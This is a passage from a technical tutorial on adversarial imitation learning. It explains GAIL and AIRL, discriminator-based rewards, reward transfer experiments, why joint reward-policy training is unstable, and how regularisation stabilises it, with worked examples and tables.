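$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d_{\pi_E}(s,a) + d_{\pi}(s,a)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1 - D^*(s,a)} = \log \frac{d_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d_{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

A well-trained classifier thus estimates how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the learner does, without computing either occupancy measure. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical.

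In practice, GAIL never solves either side of the game completely. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step that makes the discriminator better at separating these records from the demonstrations.
3. Score each recorded pair with the reward $-\log(1 - D)$, and take one reinforcement learning step to increase the total. The step limits how far the policy's action probabilities can change.

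Suppose the learner in the commuter example takes each road half the time, while the commuter takes the back road 80 per cent of the time. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.62 for the back road and 0.29 for the motorway, so the rewards are 0.96 and 0.34 and the learner shifts towards the back road. If it overshoots to 95 per cent, the rewards become 0.61 and 1.61, which favours the motorway. At 80 per cent, both rewards are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The learner's policy now matches the commuter's, but the reward no longer reflects the commuter's dislike of traffic.

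*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that GAIL recovers a policy, but its discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because an optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

### How well GAIL imitates

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded demonstrations of its behaviour and hid the reward from the learner. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows the average true score on the five walking and running tasks with the smallest number of demonstrations they tried.

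| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,052 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size on the humanoid, which has 376 observed variables and 17 controls. Behaviour cloning did not reach 60 per cent of the expert's performance on this task even with 240 demonstrations. On three easy tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, feature matching was often about as good as GAIL.

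GAIL performed worse than behaviour cloning on Reacher, a task in which an arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, which was worse than a random policy's −43. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.

GAIL needed little expert data but many trials of its own. For the half-cheetah, it used about 200 recorded state-action pairs from the expert and 25 million from its own trials. Ho and Ermon say it needed about as many trials as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. Running that many trials is practical in a simulator but not on a robot that can crack plates. Even so, GAIL has led to many variants, according to a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

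### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

GAIL's formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is one of several ways to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. The formulas are easier to compare using the log-odds $\ell = \log D - \log(1-D)$, which for an optimal discriminator is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. The table gives each formula's reward for three state-action pairs, which the expert visits four times as often as the learner, equally often, and a quarter as often.

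| Formula | Expert 4 times as often | Equally often | Expert a quarter as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GAIL, heuristic variant: $\log D$ | −0.22 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| AIRL: $\ell$ | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| FAIRL: $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | −5.55 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first formula strongly encourages the learner to visit state-action pairs it has neglected, but barely discourages it from overusing others, because the rewards for overused pairs level off near zero. The heuristic variant does the reverse. AIRL's formula treats the two kinds of mismatch symmetrically. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how FAIRL, a variant of AIRL, gives a small reward for pairs the learner visits slightly more often than the expert and a steep penalty for pairs the expert visits much more often than the learner. The paper also presents an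 automatic search for better formulas.

The last two formulas correspond to two standard measures of mismatch. If we scale both occupancy measures to sum to one and average each reward over the learner's own behaviour, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\pi_E}), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[-\ell e^{\ell}] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_{\pi_E} \,\|\, d_\pi).$$

Both averages are highest when the learner matches the expert. The first especially penalizes a learner for doing things the expert never does, and the second for leaving out things the expert does. But the policy step holds the discriminator fixed, so it can still move the learner in the wrong direction. For the commuter's learner at 50–50, FAIRL's reward is −0.75 for the back road and 0.37 for the motorway, which in this one-step problem pushes the learner away from the expert.

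The sign of the reward also affects what the learner does. GAIL's reward is always positive, so if a fall ends the episode, a learner earns more just by staying upright. With $\log D$, which is always negative, it can earn more by falling quickly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that the form of the reward has a large effect in tasks like these, and that choosing a suitable one requires some knowledge of the true reward. The log-odds can take either sign, and *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses them for GAIL as well as AIRL.

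### AIRL: a discriminator that contains a reward

GAIL's discriminator ends up with nothing to report because it estimates a ratio, and the ratio becomes 1. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a way round this. We already know the learner's half of the ratio, since we can compute the probability of anything its policy does. If we build that into the discriminator, only the expert's half is left to learn:

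$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp\{R(\tau)\}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp\{R(\tau)\} + q(\tau)}.$$

This discriminator is optimal when $\exp\{R(\tau)\}/Z$ equals the probability of $\tau$ under the expert, regardless of the learner's policy. Finn and colleagues proved that training it is equivalent to guided cost learning, so that earlier method is a kind of GAN.

They did not test the idea. Fu and colleagues did, and found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. With 50 demonstrations of the ant, it scored 461, while the expert scored 1,538. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, judges single steps instead:

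$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f(s,a,s')}}.$$

The log-odds of this discriminator are $f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Summed over a trajectory, they equal the total of $f$ plus the usual bonus for unlikely actions, so the policy step is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward. A GAN would keep the old $\pi$ inside the discriminator while improving the policy, but AIRL updates it along with the policy. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) therefore argues that AIRL's policy update doesn't match any known adversarial objective.

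At the optimum, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now that means $\exp f = \pi_E$, so $f = \log \pi_E$. The discriminator's output is flat, yet $f$ is not. Unfortunately, this $f$ is the trivial estimator from the section on ambiguity, which is no use once the dynamics change. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ depends only on the state. The other terms in $f$ have the form of potential shaping, so $h$ can absorb whatever part of $f$ comes from the dynamics. After training, we keep $g$ as the reward and discard $h$.

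To see when this works, note that under deterministic dynamics a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward has $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is its soft value function. So at the optimum

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

If state $s$ can lead to two different next states, $h - V$ must be the same at both, because nothing else in the equation depends on $s'$. When chains of such links connect all the states, $h - V$ is constant, so $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. The guarantee therefore requires a soft-optimal expert, a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics with all states linked, and training that reaches the optimum.

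### New mazes and disabled ants

Fu and colleagues first checked this on random problems with 16 states, where the reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. When $g$ depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward. When $g$ also depended on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and after the dynamics changed, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random.

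They then tried two harder tests of transfer. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze, passing a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, the simulated ant learns to run with four working legs, then has two front legs shrunken and disabled for the test. In both cases, they learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the changed one.

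Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to retrace the old route, which was now blocked. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. GAIL's policy, transferred directly, failed to move the ant forwards and scored −59.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with their own versions of the environments. Each number below is an average of five runs.

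| New policy trained on | Ant, Fu and colleagues | Ant, Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, Qureshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 | 175.5 | −8.1 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | Did not move forwards | 46.1 | −19.3 |

The re-test confirms that the state-only reward transfers better. In both studies, the disabled ant trained with that reward scored about 41 per cent of what it scored with the true reward.

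Qureshi and colleagues attribute the loss to AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state. The ant's true reward includes a penalty for large forces at the joints, which a function of the state alone cannot express. Without this penalty, the ant moves too aggressively and sometimes flips over.

Their alternative keeps a reward that depends on both states and actions, and also trains the policy to seek states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. It scored 348 with the ant and −7.0 in the maze. This suggests that a reward can transfer without being restricted to states, although there is no comparable proof that the method recovers the true reward.

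Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also makes ordinary imitation harder. With 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840, GAIL 1,643 and the expert 1,811. On the ant, AIRL scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the expert 1,538. With a state-only reward, AIRL's half-cheetah score fell to 892. In the re-test, which used 20 demonstrations, it fell from 1,826 to 121. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance whether to optimise for imitation or for transfer.

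### The 2024 re-examination

Several later studies reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and some blamed the requirement that all states be linked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement isn't always sufficient. In their example, an agent in the middle of three states moves to each of the three with probability one third, and once it enters an outer state, it stays there. The middle state links all three, but if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, its behaviour can't reveal which state it prefers. Fu and colleagues were too general in stating the requirement for random as well as deterministic dynamics.

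Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, $\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$, where $P$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy. Their example fails this condition because the rank is 1 rather than 2. But the new condition is also flawed. $P$ averages over actions, while an expert's choices depend on the reward only through the differences between actions. If actions have no effect and the agent moves at random among all the states, the condition holds, yet every state-only reward fits the expert's behavior.

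The test can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert chooses them equally often. $P$ is unchanged and still fails the test, but the behaviour now determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition from Cao and colleagues compares the actions' effects directly and gives the right answer in both cases.

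A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), argues that the rank condition almost always holds when the state space is large and the transition matrix is random. It concludes that AIRL's framework is sound and that AIRL's failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. But the argument relies on the flawed rank condition, so it doesn't show that the framework is sound.

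The evidence about the algorithm is more convincing because it comes from experiments. The 2024 re-examination compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from trials of the current policy, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old trials and adds an entropy bonus. SAC imitated experts faster, but rewards learned with it transferred badly. In all five tests, three with a changed maze and two with a changed ant (disabled legs or legs twice as long), the best combination was to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy on it with SAC. This came close to training on the true reward.

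It is less clear why SAC's rewards transfer badly. Zhang and colleagues derive an extra term in them that depends on the original dynamics, but they assume an expert who maximises reward without an entropy bonus. The term disappears for the soft-optimal expert in AIRL's theory. The follow-up attributes the problem more to the old trials, which come from policies the learner has since abandoned and may make training less stable.

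The point in training at which the reward is taken could also matter, because the discriminator keeps adapting to the latest policy. Fu and colleagues warned that this can make a reward from the end of training hard to reuse, and they mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds to reduce the problem. In the 2024 tests, rewards taken from six different points late in training with PPO all transferred well.

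## Why learning reward and policy together is unstable

GAIL and AIRL train the policy on a reward that changes every round. Some change is intended, because the discriminator has to keep finding the remaining differences between learner and expert. But the reward and policy are each updated using the latest version of the other, so an error in one can spread to the other. *AMP* (2021), which introduced an adversarial method for making simulated characters move like people in motion-capture recordings, calls such algorithms "notoriously unstable".

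### The reward depends on the current policy

Suppose a state-action pair makes up 20 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 5 per cent of the learner's. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward for the pair is $\log(0.2/0.05) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The reward falls to $\log 1 = 0$ once the learner matches the expert, and to about −0.69 if the learner overshoots to 40 per cent. It changes while the expert's aims stay the same because it measures the current difference between learner and expert. This makes it a poor guide to how much the expert values a given pair.

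*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for a language model that learns to imitate another model's answers. In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse. The reward for A then exceeds the reward for B by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. By the same formula, this difference halves to 1.39 when the student gives each answer equally often, and falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

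A demonstrator whose preferences change is a separate problem. If the commuter from the first section comes to hate queues, the correct value of $w$ rises whether or not anyone is training a policy. An adversarial reward changes even when every demonstration comes from one expert with fixed preferences. Freezing the reward would stop those changes, but if the commuter's preferences had changed, it would leave the machine optimizing for their old preferences.

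The reward describes the difference between the expert and the learner's current policy, so it is valid only near that policy. If the commuter takes the back road on 80 per cent of days and the learner uses each of the two roads half the time, the rewards are 0.47 for the back road and −0.92 for the motorway. A learner that fully optimised these rewards would nearly always take the back road. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, the new rewards are −0.21 and 3.00, and a learner that fully optimised those would take the motorway every day. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* makes the general point that such a reward reliably reduces the mismatch only if policy updates are small, and that a policy that maximises it will usually not match the expert.

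AIRL avoids part of the problem, because its policy step also includes a bonus for unlikely actions. The function $f$ inside its discriminator equals the log-odds plus $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. With an ideal discriminator, that works out as

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log \frac{d_{\pi_E}(s)}{d_{\pi}(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$. The learner's own action probabilities have cancelled. For the commuter, $f$ is $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.2$ whatever the learner does, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward matches the commuter at once.

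In longer tasks the second term still changes with the learner, but the same paper proves that any update that raises the policy's score on $f$ plus the bonus, however large, brings the policy closer to the expert in KL divergence. This guarantee is stronger than GAIL's, but it assumes an ideal discriminator, and most of the rest of this section is about discriminators that are far from ideal.

### Value estimates lag behind

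An agent also needs to know how good each state is in the long run. It usually estimates this with a second neural network, called a critic, which learns from past rewards. Suppose the reward for every step rises by 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct value of every state then rises by

$$0.1 \times (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10.$$

It doesn't take much to cause such a shift. GAIL's reward rises by about 0.1 when the discriminator's output goes from 0.40 to 0.46.

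If the critic updates each value from one step of reward plus its old estimate for the next state, each sweep closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap. After 100 sweeps the values are still about 3.7 too low, and by then the reward has probably changed again. Methods that add up real rewards over many steps catch up faster. If the critic has caught up in some states but not in others, a change of 0.1 in the reward can make an action that leads to an updated state look nearly 10 points better than an equally good alternative. In a task of fixed length, an equal error in every state would be harmless, because it wouldn't affect which action looks best.

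Stored experience also goes out of date. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a version of the training loop in which the agent keeps its experience in a replay buffer. If the buffer also stores rewards, the policy learns from the scores of earlier discriminators. The scores are easy to recompute, but the actions in the buffer still come from earlier policies, so a discriminator trained on them compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that a larger buffer reaches back to older policies, and warns that adversarial methods need careful regularisation, especially when they reuse old data.

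An outdated policy can in turn make the reward updates inaccurate. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) analyses a non-adversarial method that also alternates single policy and reward updates. The correct reward update compares the expert with the optimal policy for the current reward, but the algorithm has only its latest policy, which may be far from optimal.

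In the commuter example, suppose the penalty $w$ has reached 0.6, slightly above the correct value of 0.55. The soft-optimal policy for 0.6 queues for 3.1 minutes a day, while the commuter queues for 3.6, so the update should lower $w$. But if the policy still takes each road half the time, it queues for 6 minutes, and the update raises $w$ further. Zeng and colleagues' proof that their method converges requires the policy to adapt faster than the reward.

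### Where neither side has data

A discriminator learns to separate the expert's data only from the learner's data. This matters because, as Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, an updated policy may well visit situations that neither the expert nor the old policy ever reached, where the discriminator's output can be almost anything.

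Suppose an expert driver keeps to the centre of the lane, at $x = 0$, while the learner drives a metre to the left, at $x = -1$. A simple discriminator with log-odds of $4(x + 0.5)$ separates them well, giving 2 to the expert and −2 to the learner, but it gives 14 to a position three metres to the right, in the ditch. If the log-odds are used as the reward, the learner will pass through the centre of the lane and keep going. The discriminator is then trained on examples from the right-hand side, and its slope reverses. A neural network can represent a reward that is highest at the centre, which this linear function cannot, but it has no more data about the ditch.

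Diwan and colleagues tested how AMP's discriminator scores motions away from the expert data by adding increasing amounts of noise to expert motions. On average, the scores fell with distance from the expert motions, as they should. But at any given distance the scores varied widely compared with their mean, so two equally distant motions could receive very different rewards.

A policy can exploit such errors if the discriminator stops learning. *ASE* (2022), which teaches simulated characters reusable skills, cites earlier findings that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often develop unnatural movements that score well. In joint training, the discriminator trains on those movements in the next round and learns to score them lower, so constant updating corrects some of the errors it creates.

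### A discriminator that is too good

A discriminator can be too accurate to give the policy a useful reward. If it separates learner from expert perfectly, its output is close to zero for everything the learner does. Suppose it outputs 0.001 for one movement and 0.0001 for another. GAIL's formula, $-\log(1-D)$, gives rewards of about 0.001 and 0.0001. The second movement may be much less lifelike than the first, yet the policy receives almost the same reward for both.

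A constant reward $c$ teaches the policy nothing about which action to choose. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to its reward, and with a constant reward the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[c\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = c\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Only random noise remains. Using $\log D$ as the reward avoids the flat region, but the reward then tends towards minus infinity, which causes other problems.

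A discriminator can perfectly separate the policy's behavior from the demonstrations even when the policy imitates them well. Human walking uses only a small fraction of the ways a body could move, and a robot with a slight tremor may stay just outside that range however well it walks. Arjovsky and Bottou proved in 2017, for GANs in general, that a perfect discriminator exists whenever the two sets of data don't overlap, and that its output is constant in the region around each set.

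GAIL's reward has the opposite problem when the learner does well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that it grows sharply as $D$ approaches 1, so small changes in the discriminator cause large changes in the policy. If the discriminator's output for a state-action pair rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the reward jumps from 4.6 to 6.9.

Training the discriminator less can also cause problems. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a discriminator updated only once per policy step lags behind the policy, and the resulting reward is noisy and easy to exploit. The usual convergence proof for GANs offers little help, since it assumes that the discriminator trains to completion before each small policy update. Practitioners avoid this because the learning signal would vanish.

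### How the game can cycle

All the problems so far involve estimation errors or updates that are too large. The game between reward and policy can fail to settle even without them. Take a reward with one feature and let $w$ be its weight. Let $g$ be the feature gap, the expert's total minus the learner's, so the imitation gap is $wg$. The reward player changes $w$ to increase this product, and the policy player changes $g$ to reduce it. If both take a small step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

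$$w' = w + \eta g, \qquad g' = g - \eta w.$$

Equilibrium is at $w = g = 0$, where the learner matches the expert and the reward gives no reason to change. Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms:

$$w'^2 + g'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(w^2 + g^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step, whatever the starting point. With $\eta = 0.1$, a starting weight of 0 and a starting gap of 1, the players move as follows:

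| Step | Reward weight $w$ | Feature gap $g$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.08 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −0.06 | −1.17 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −1.26 | −0.04 | 1.26 |
| 63 | −0.01 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −0.85 | −1.41 | 1.64 |

By step 16 the learner almost exactly matches the expert. But the weight has been rising throughout and is now near its peak, so the learner keeps adding more of the feature. The weight falls only after the learner has overshot, and by the time the weight returns to zero, the learner is further above the expert than it was below at the start.

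However, the gap averaged over the first 63 steps is less than 0.001 in size. A mixture that picked one of those 63 policies at random would imitate the expert almost perfectly, while the newest policy is worse than the one training began with. This is also why Syed and Schapire's guarantee covered a mixture of policies, but GAIL and AIRL users normally keep the newest policy.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.01$ and ten times as many steps, the distance grows by 5 per cent instead of 64. If the players take turns, so that the policy responds to the updated weight, the distance stays bounded but the players keep circling. Damping, such as a strong enough penalty on $w$, can turn the spiral inwards.

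Real training has some damping built in, for example from the entropy bonus, so the toy game shows only that cycling is possible. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes the unstable training of adversarial methods to this game structure. In language-model experiments, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student. The rate averaged 89 per cent over 748 updates, but it fell below 50 per cent six times, with a low of 41, which means the student's answer scored higher more often than the teacher's at those points. When half of each discriminator batch came from earlier versions of the student, there was only one such dip. These figures come from a single run with each method, and they reflect changes in the student as well as in the discriminator.

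### Tests on a walking humanoid

Diwan and colleagues ran the most direct tests of these problems, on a simulated humanoid that learned to walk with AMP. In one test, they stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples but kept training the discriminator, then ran the frozen policy repeatedly and recorded its rewards. The rewards varied widely between runs, and their range differed greatly between the three stopping points. The variance was smaller for policies that had trained for longer, which fits the idea that the discriminator is least reliable when the learner and expert behave very differently. Even a fixed reward would vary somewhat between runs, because the same policy produces different movements each time, and the test didn't include one for comparison.

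They also tested whether the discriminator could become perfectly accurate. They trained policies for 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples on a set of 74 walking clips, froze each policy and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1.0 within 75 iterations in every case. Its output for the policy's movements dropped to nearly zero, and so did its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the movement changes slightly. This shows that a flat reward is a real danger, although in normal training the policy would have kept changing during those 75 iterations.

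They also mapped the reward directly in a small maze where the expert follows an L-shaped path to a goal. For one fixed position, they plotted the reward for each possible next position as training went on. The expert's path never changed, but AMP's reward for the same moves did, because the discriminator kept giving lower scores to whatever the current policy was doing.

AMP's performance could get worse with more training. In a task that required a particular style of walking, its performance fluctuated throughout the run and had visibly deteriorated at 16 million samples, although the policy eventually learned the task. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to the changing reward, which is plausible, but snapshots from training can't rule out other causes.

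### Training a new policy on the final reward

If joint training has found the expert's goal, a new policy should be able to learn the task from the final reward alone. This is a stricter test than checking that the original policy performs well, because that policy may have learned from a long series of temporary rewards, none of them adequate by itself. In the guided cost learning experiments with a pouring robot, a new policy trained on the final reward did far worse than the original.

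In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) applied the test to a method based on GAIL. They gave it 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated bodies, froze the final reward and trained new policies from scratch in the same environment, so a change in dynamics could not explain the results. The new ant policy ended with a negative score. The hopper, walker and humanoid policies improved at first, then stalled well below the expert's performance.

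Classical methods are less prone to this failure. Sapora and colleagues explain that methods such as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning solve for the policy completely each time they change the reward, so the final reward is already known to be capable of producing good behaviour. GAIL takes only small policy steps between reward changes, so it lacks that assurance.

They then trained the discriminator on the learner's whole history, averaged five discriminators, occasionally restarted the policy from random weights and made some smaller adjustments. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better. The demonstrations were the same, so a shortage of expert data can't explain the original failure. The changes also match the causes described above. Training on the whole history keeps the discriminator from forgetting old mistakes, and the restarts expose it to the clumsy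 early behaviour that any new policy will show.

Other frozen rewards have worked. *ASE* reused a fixed discriminator to keep a character's movements natural while it learned new tasks. The character could move only through a low-level policy that had already learned natural skills, which largely kept it from exploiting the discriminator's errors. The reward also had a separate term for the task itself, so the discriminator supplied only part of the reward, rather than all of it as in GAIL.

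AIRL's state-only rewards also transferred well in the 2024 tests from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, where behaviour is enough to identify the reward, a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so a strong reinforcement learning algorithm improves both. This would follow if the policy were always optimal for the latest reward, but a few small policy updates per round don't ensure that. GAIL's ideal endpoint is a counterexample because the policy matches the expert even though the reward is constant and all policies score equally under it.

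### Why adversarial training often works anyway

Adversarial methods often don't do much worse than methods with a fixed reward, despite having so many ways to fail. Diwan and colleagues compared AMP with their method, NEAR, which learns its reward from the motion data before policy training. The table gives the average distance in metres between the learner's pose and the expert's at the end of training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

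| Task and number of clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP had the lower error on four of the six tasks. Its results also varied less from run to run on five of the six, which is surprising because AMP is the method said to be unstable. NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four tasks and scored higher on two of three tasks that combined a style of movement with reaching a target.

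Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods do about as well. They suggest that the learner's constantly changing behaviour may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect. If so, their accuracy test overstates the danger, because freezing the policy removed that protection. They also acknowledge that PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in one update, may reduce the harm from unreliable rewards. In their variance test, the rewards became steadier as the policy improved, which may be another reason.

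A changing reward can help. NEAR switches to more demanding versions of its reward as the policy improves. On the crane pose, the average error was 0.94 with switching and 1.38 with a single fixed version, although the fixed version's results varied a lot between runs. The policy's return often dropped at the later switches, as one would expect if sudden changes of reward are disruptive.

Other evidence is similar. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that non-adversarial methods have had mixed results and that adversarial ones often match or beat them. In the language-model experiments, all three judges still rated the student trained against the more erratic discriminator as better than its starting point. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still trains a discriminator alongside a PPO policy.

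Most of these successes are in learning a policy, and an engineer who needs only a policy can discard the reward afterwards. Reusing the reward is harder. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) note in *FMP* that adversarial methods for humanoid motion must retrain the discriminator for every new policy, which requires the whole motion dataset each time.

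## Ways to stabilise the joint loop

In the toy game from the last section, the reward weight and the feature gap moved in a widening spiral. An entropy bonus can stop this, because it makes it costly for the learner to move far from random behaviour. Let $\mu$ be the learner's feature total, $\mu_E$ the expert's, and $\mu_0$ the total the learner would choose if there were no reward. Suppose the policy maximises

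$$w\mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}(\mu - \mu_0)^2,$$

where the squared term stands in for the entropy bonus and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$w' = w + \eta(\mu_E - \mu), \qquad \mu' = \mu + \eta\big[w - \lambda(\mu - \mu_0)\big].$$

For $\lambda$ below 2, the error is now multiplied by about $\sqrt{1 - \eta\lambda + \eta^2}$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 0.954. Both versions in the table start from a weight of 0 and a gap of 1.

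| Step | Gap, undamped | Gap, damped | Weight, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.19 | 1.24 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.01 | 1.01 |

The weight settles at $\lambda(\mu_E - \mu_0)$, which is 1 here, whereas the equilibrium weight in the undamped game is 0. The learner needs a non-zero reward to stay at $\mu_E$ despite the penalty, so the final reward still carries information about the expert. At this step size, however, the spiral still widens if the damping strength $\lambda$ is below 0.1, and at $\lambda = 10$ the error shrinks by only 1 per cent per step.

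A penalty of $\frac{c}{2}w^2$ on the reward stops the spiral just as well, but on its own it leaves the final weight at zero. With both penalties, the final weight is informative, but the learner covers only a fraction $1/(1 + c\lambda)$ of the distance from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_E$, or 91 per cent if $c = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove that penalising both the policy and the reward also reduces the data needed. The policy is penalised for departing from a reference policy, which can be uniform (the usual entropy bonus) or a clone of the expert. The reward penalty is the squared reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's data. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ trial episodes, the remaining error is on the order of $1/N + 1/K$. In comparable earlier guarantees, the error shrinks only with the square root of the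 amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data rather than ten times.

However, this error is measured in the penalised game, whose solution isn't perfect imitation, so the fast rate doesn't automatically apply to the ordinary imitation gap. Like Syed and Schapire's guarantee, the rate also holds for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not for the latest one. And if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, behaviour cloning already achieves the $1/N$ rate without any trials.

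### Smoother and slower discriminators

Practical work has concentrated on the discriminator. A gradient penalty discourages it from changing its output sharply between similar inputs, which limits the size of errors in the reward but doesn't correct their direction. In the lane-keeping example, the discriminator's log-odds were $4(x + 0.5)$, which gave 14 to a car in the ditch three metres to the right. With a slope of 1 instead of 4, the ditch would get 3.5. But the centre of the lane would get only 0.5, so the learner would still get a higher reward for driving into the ditch.

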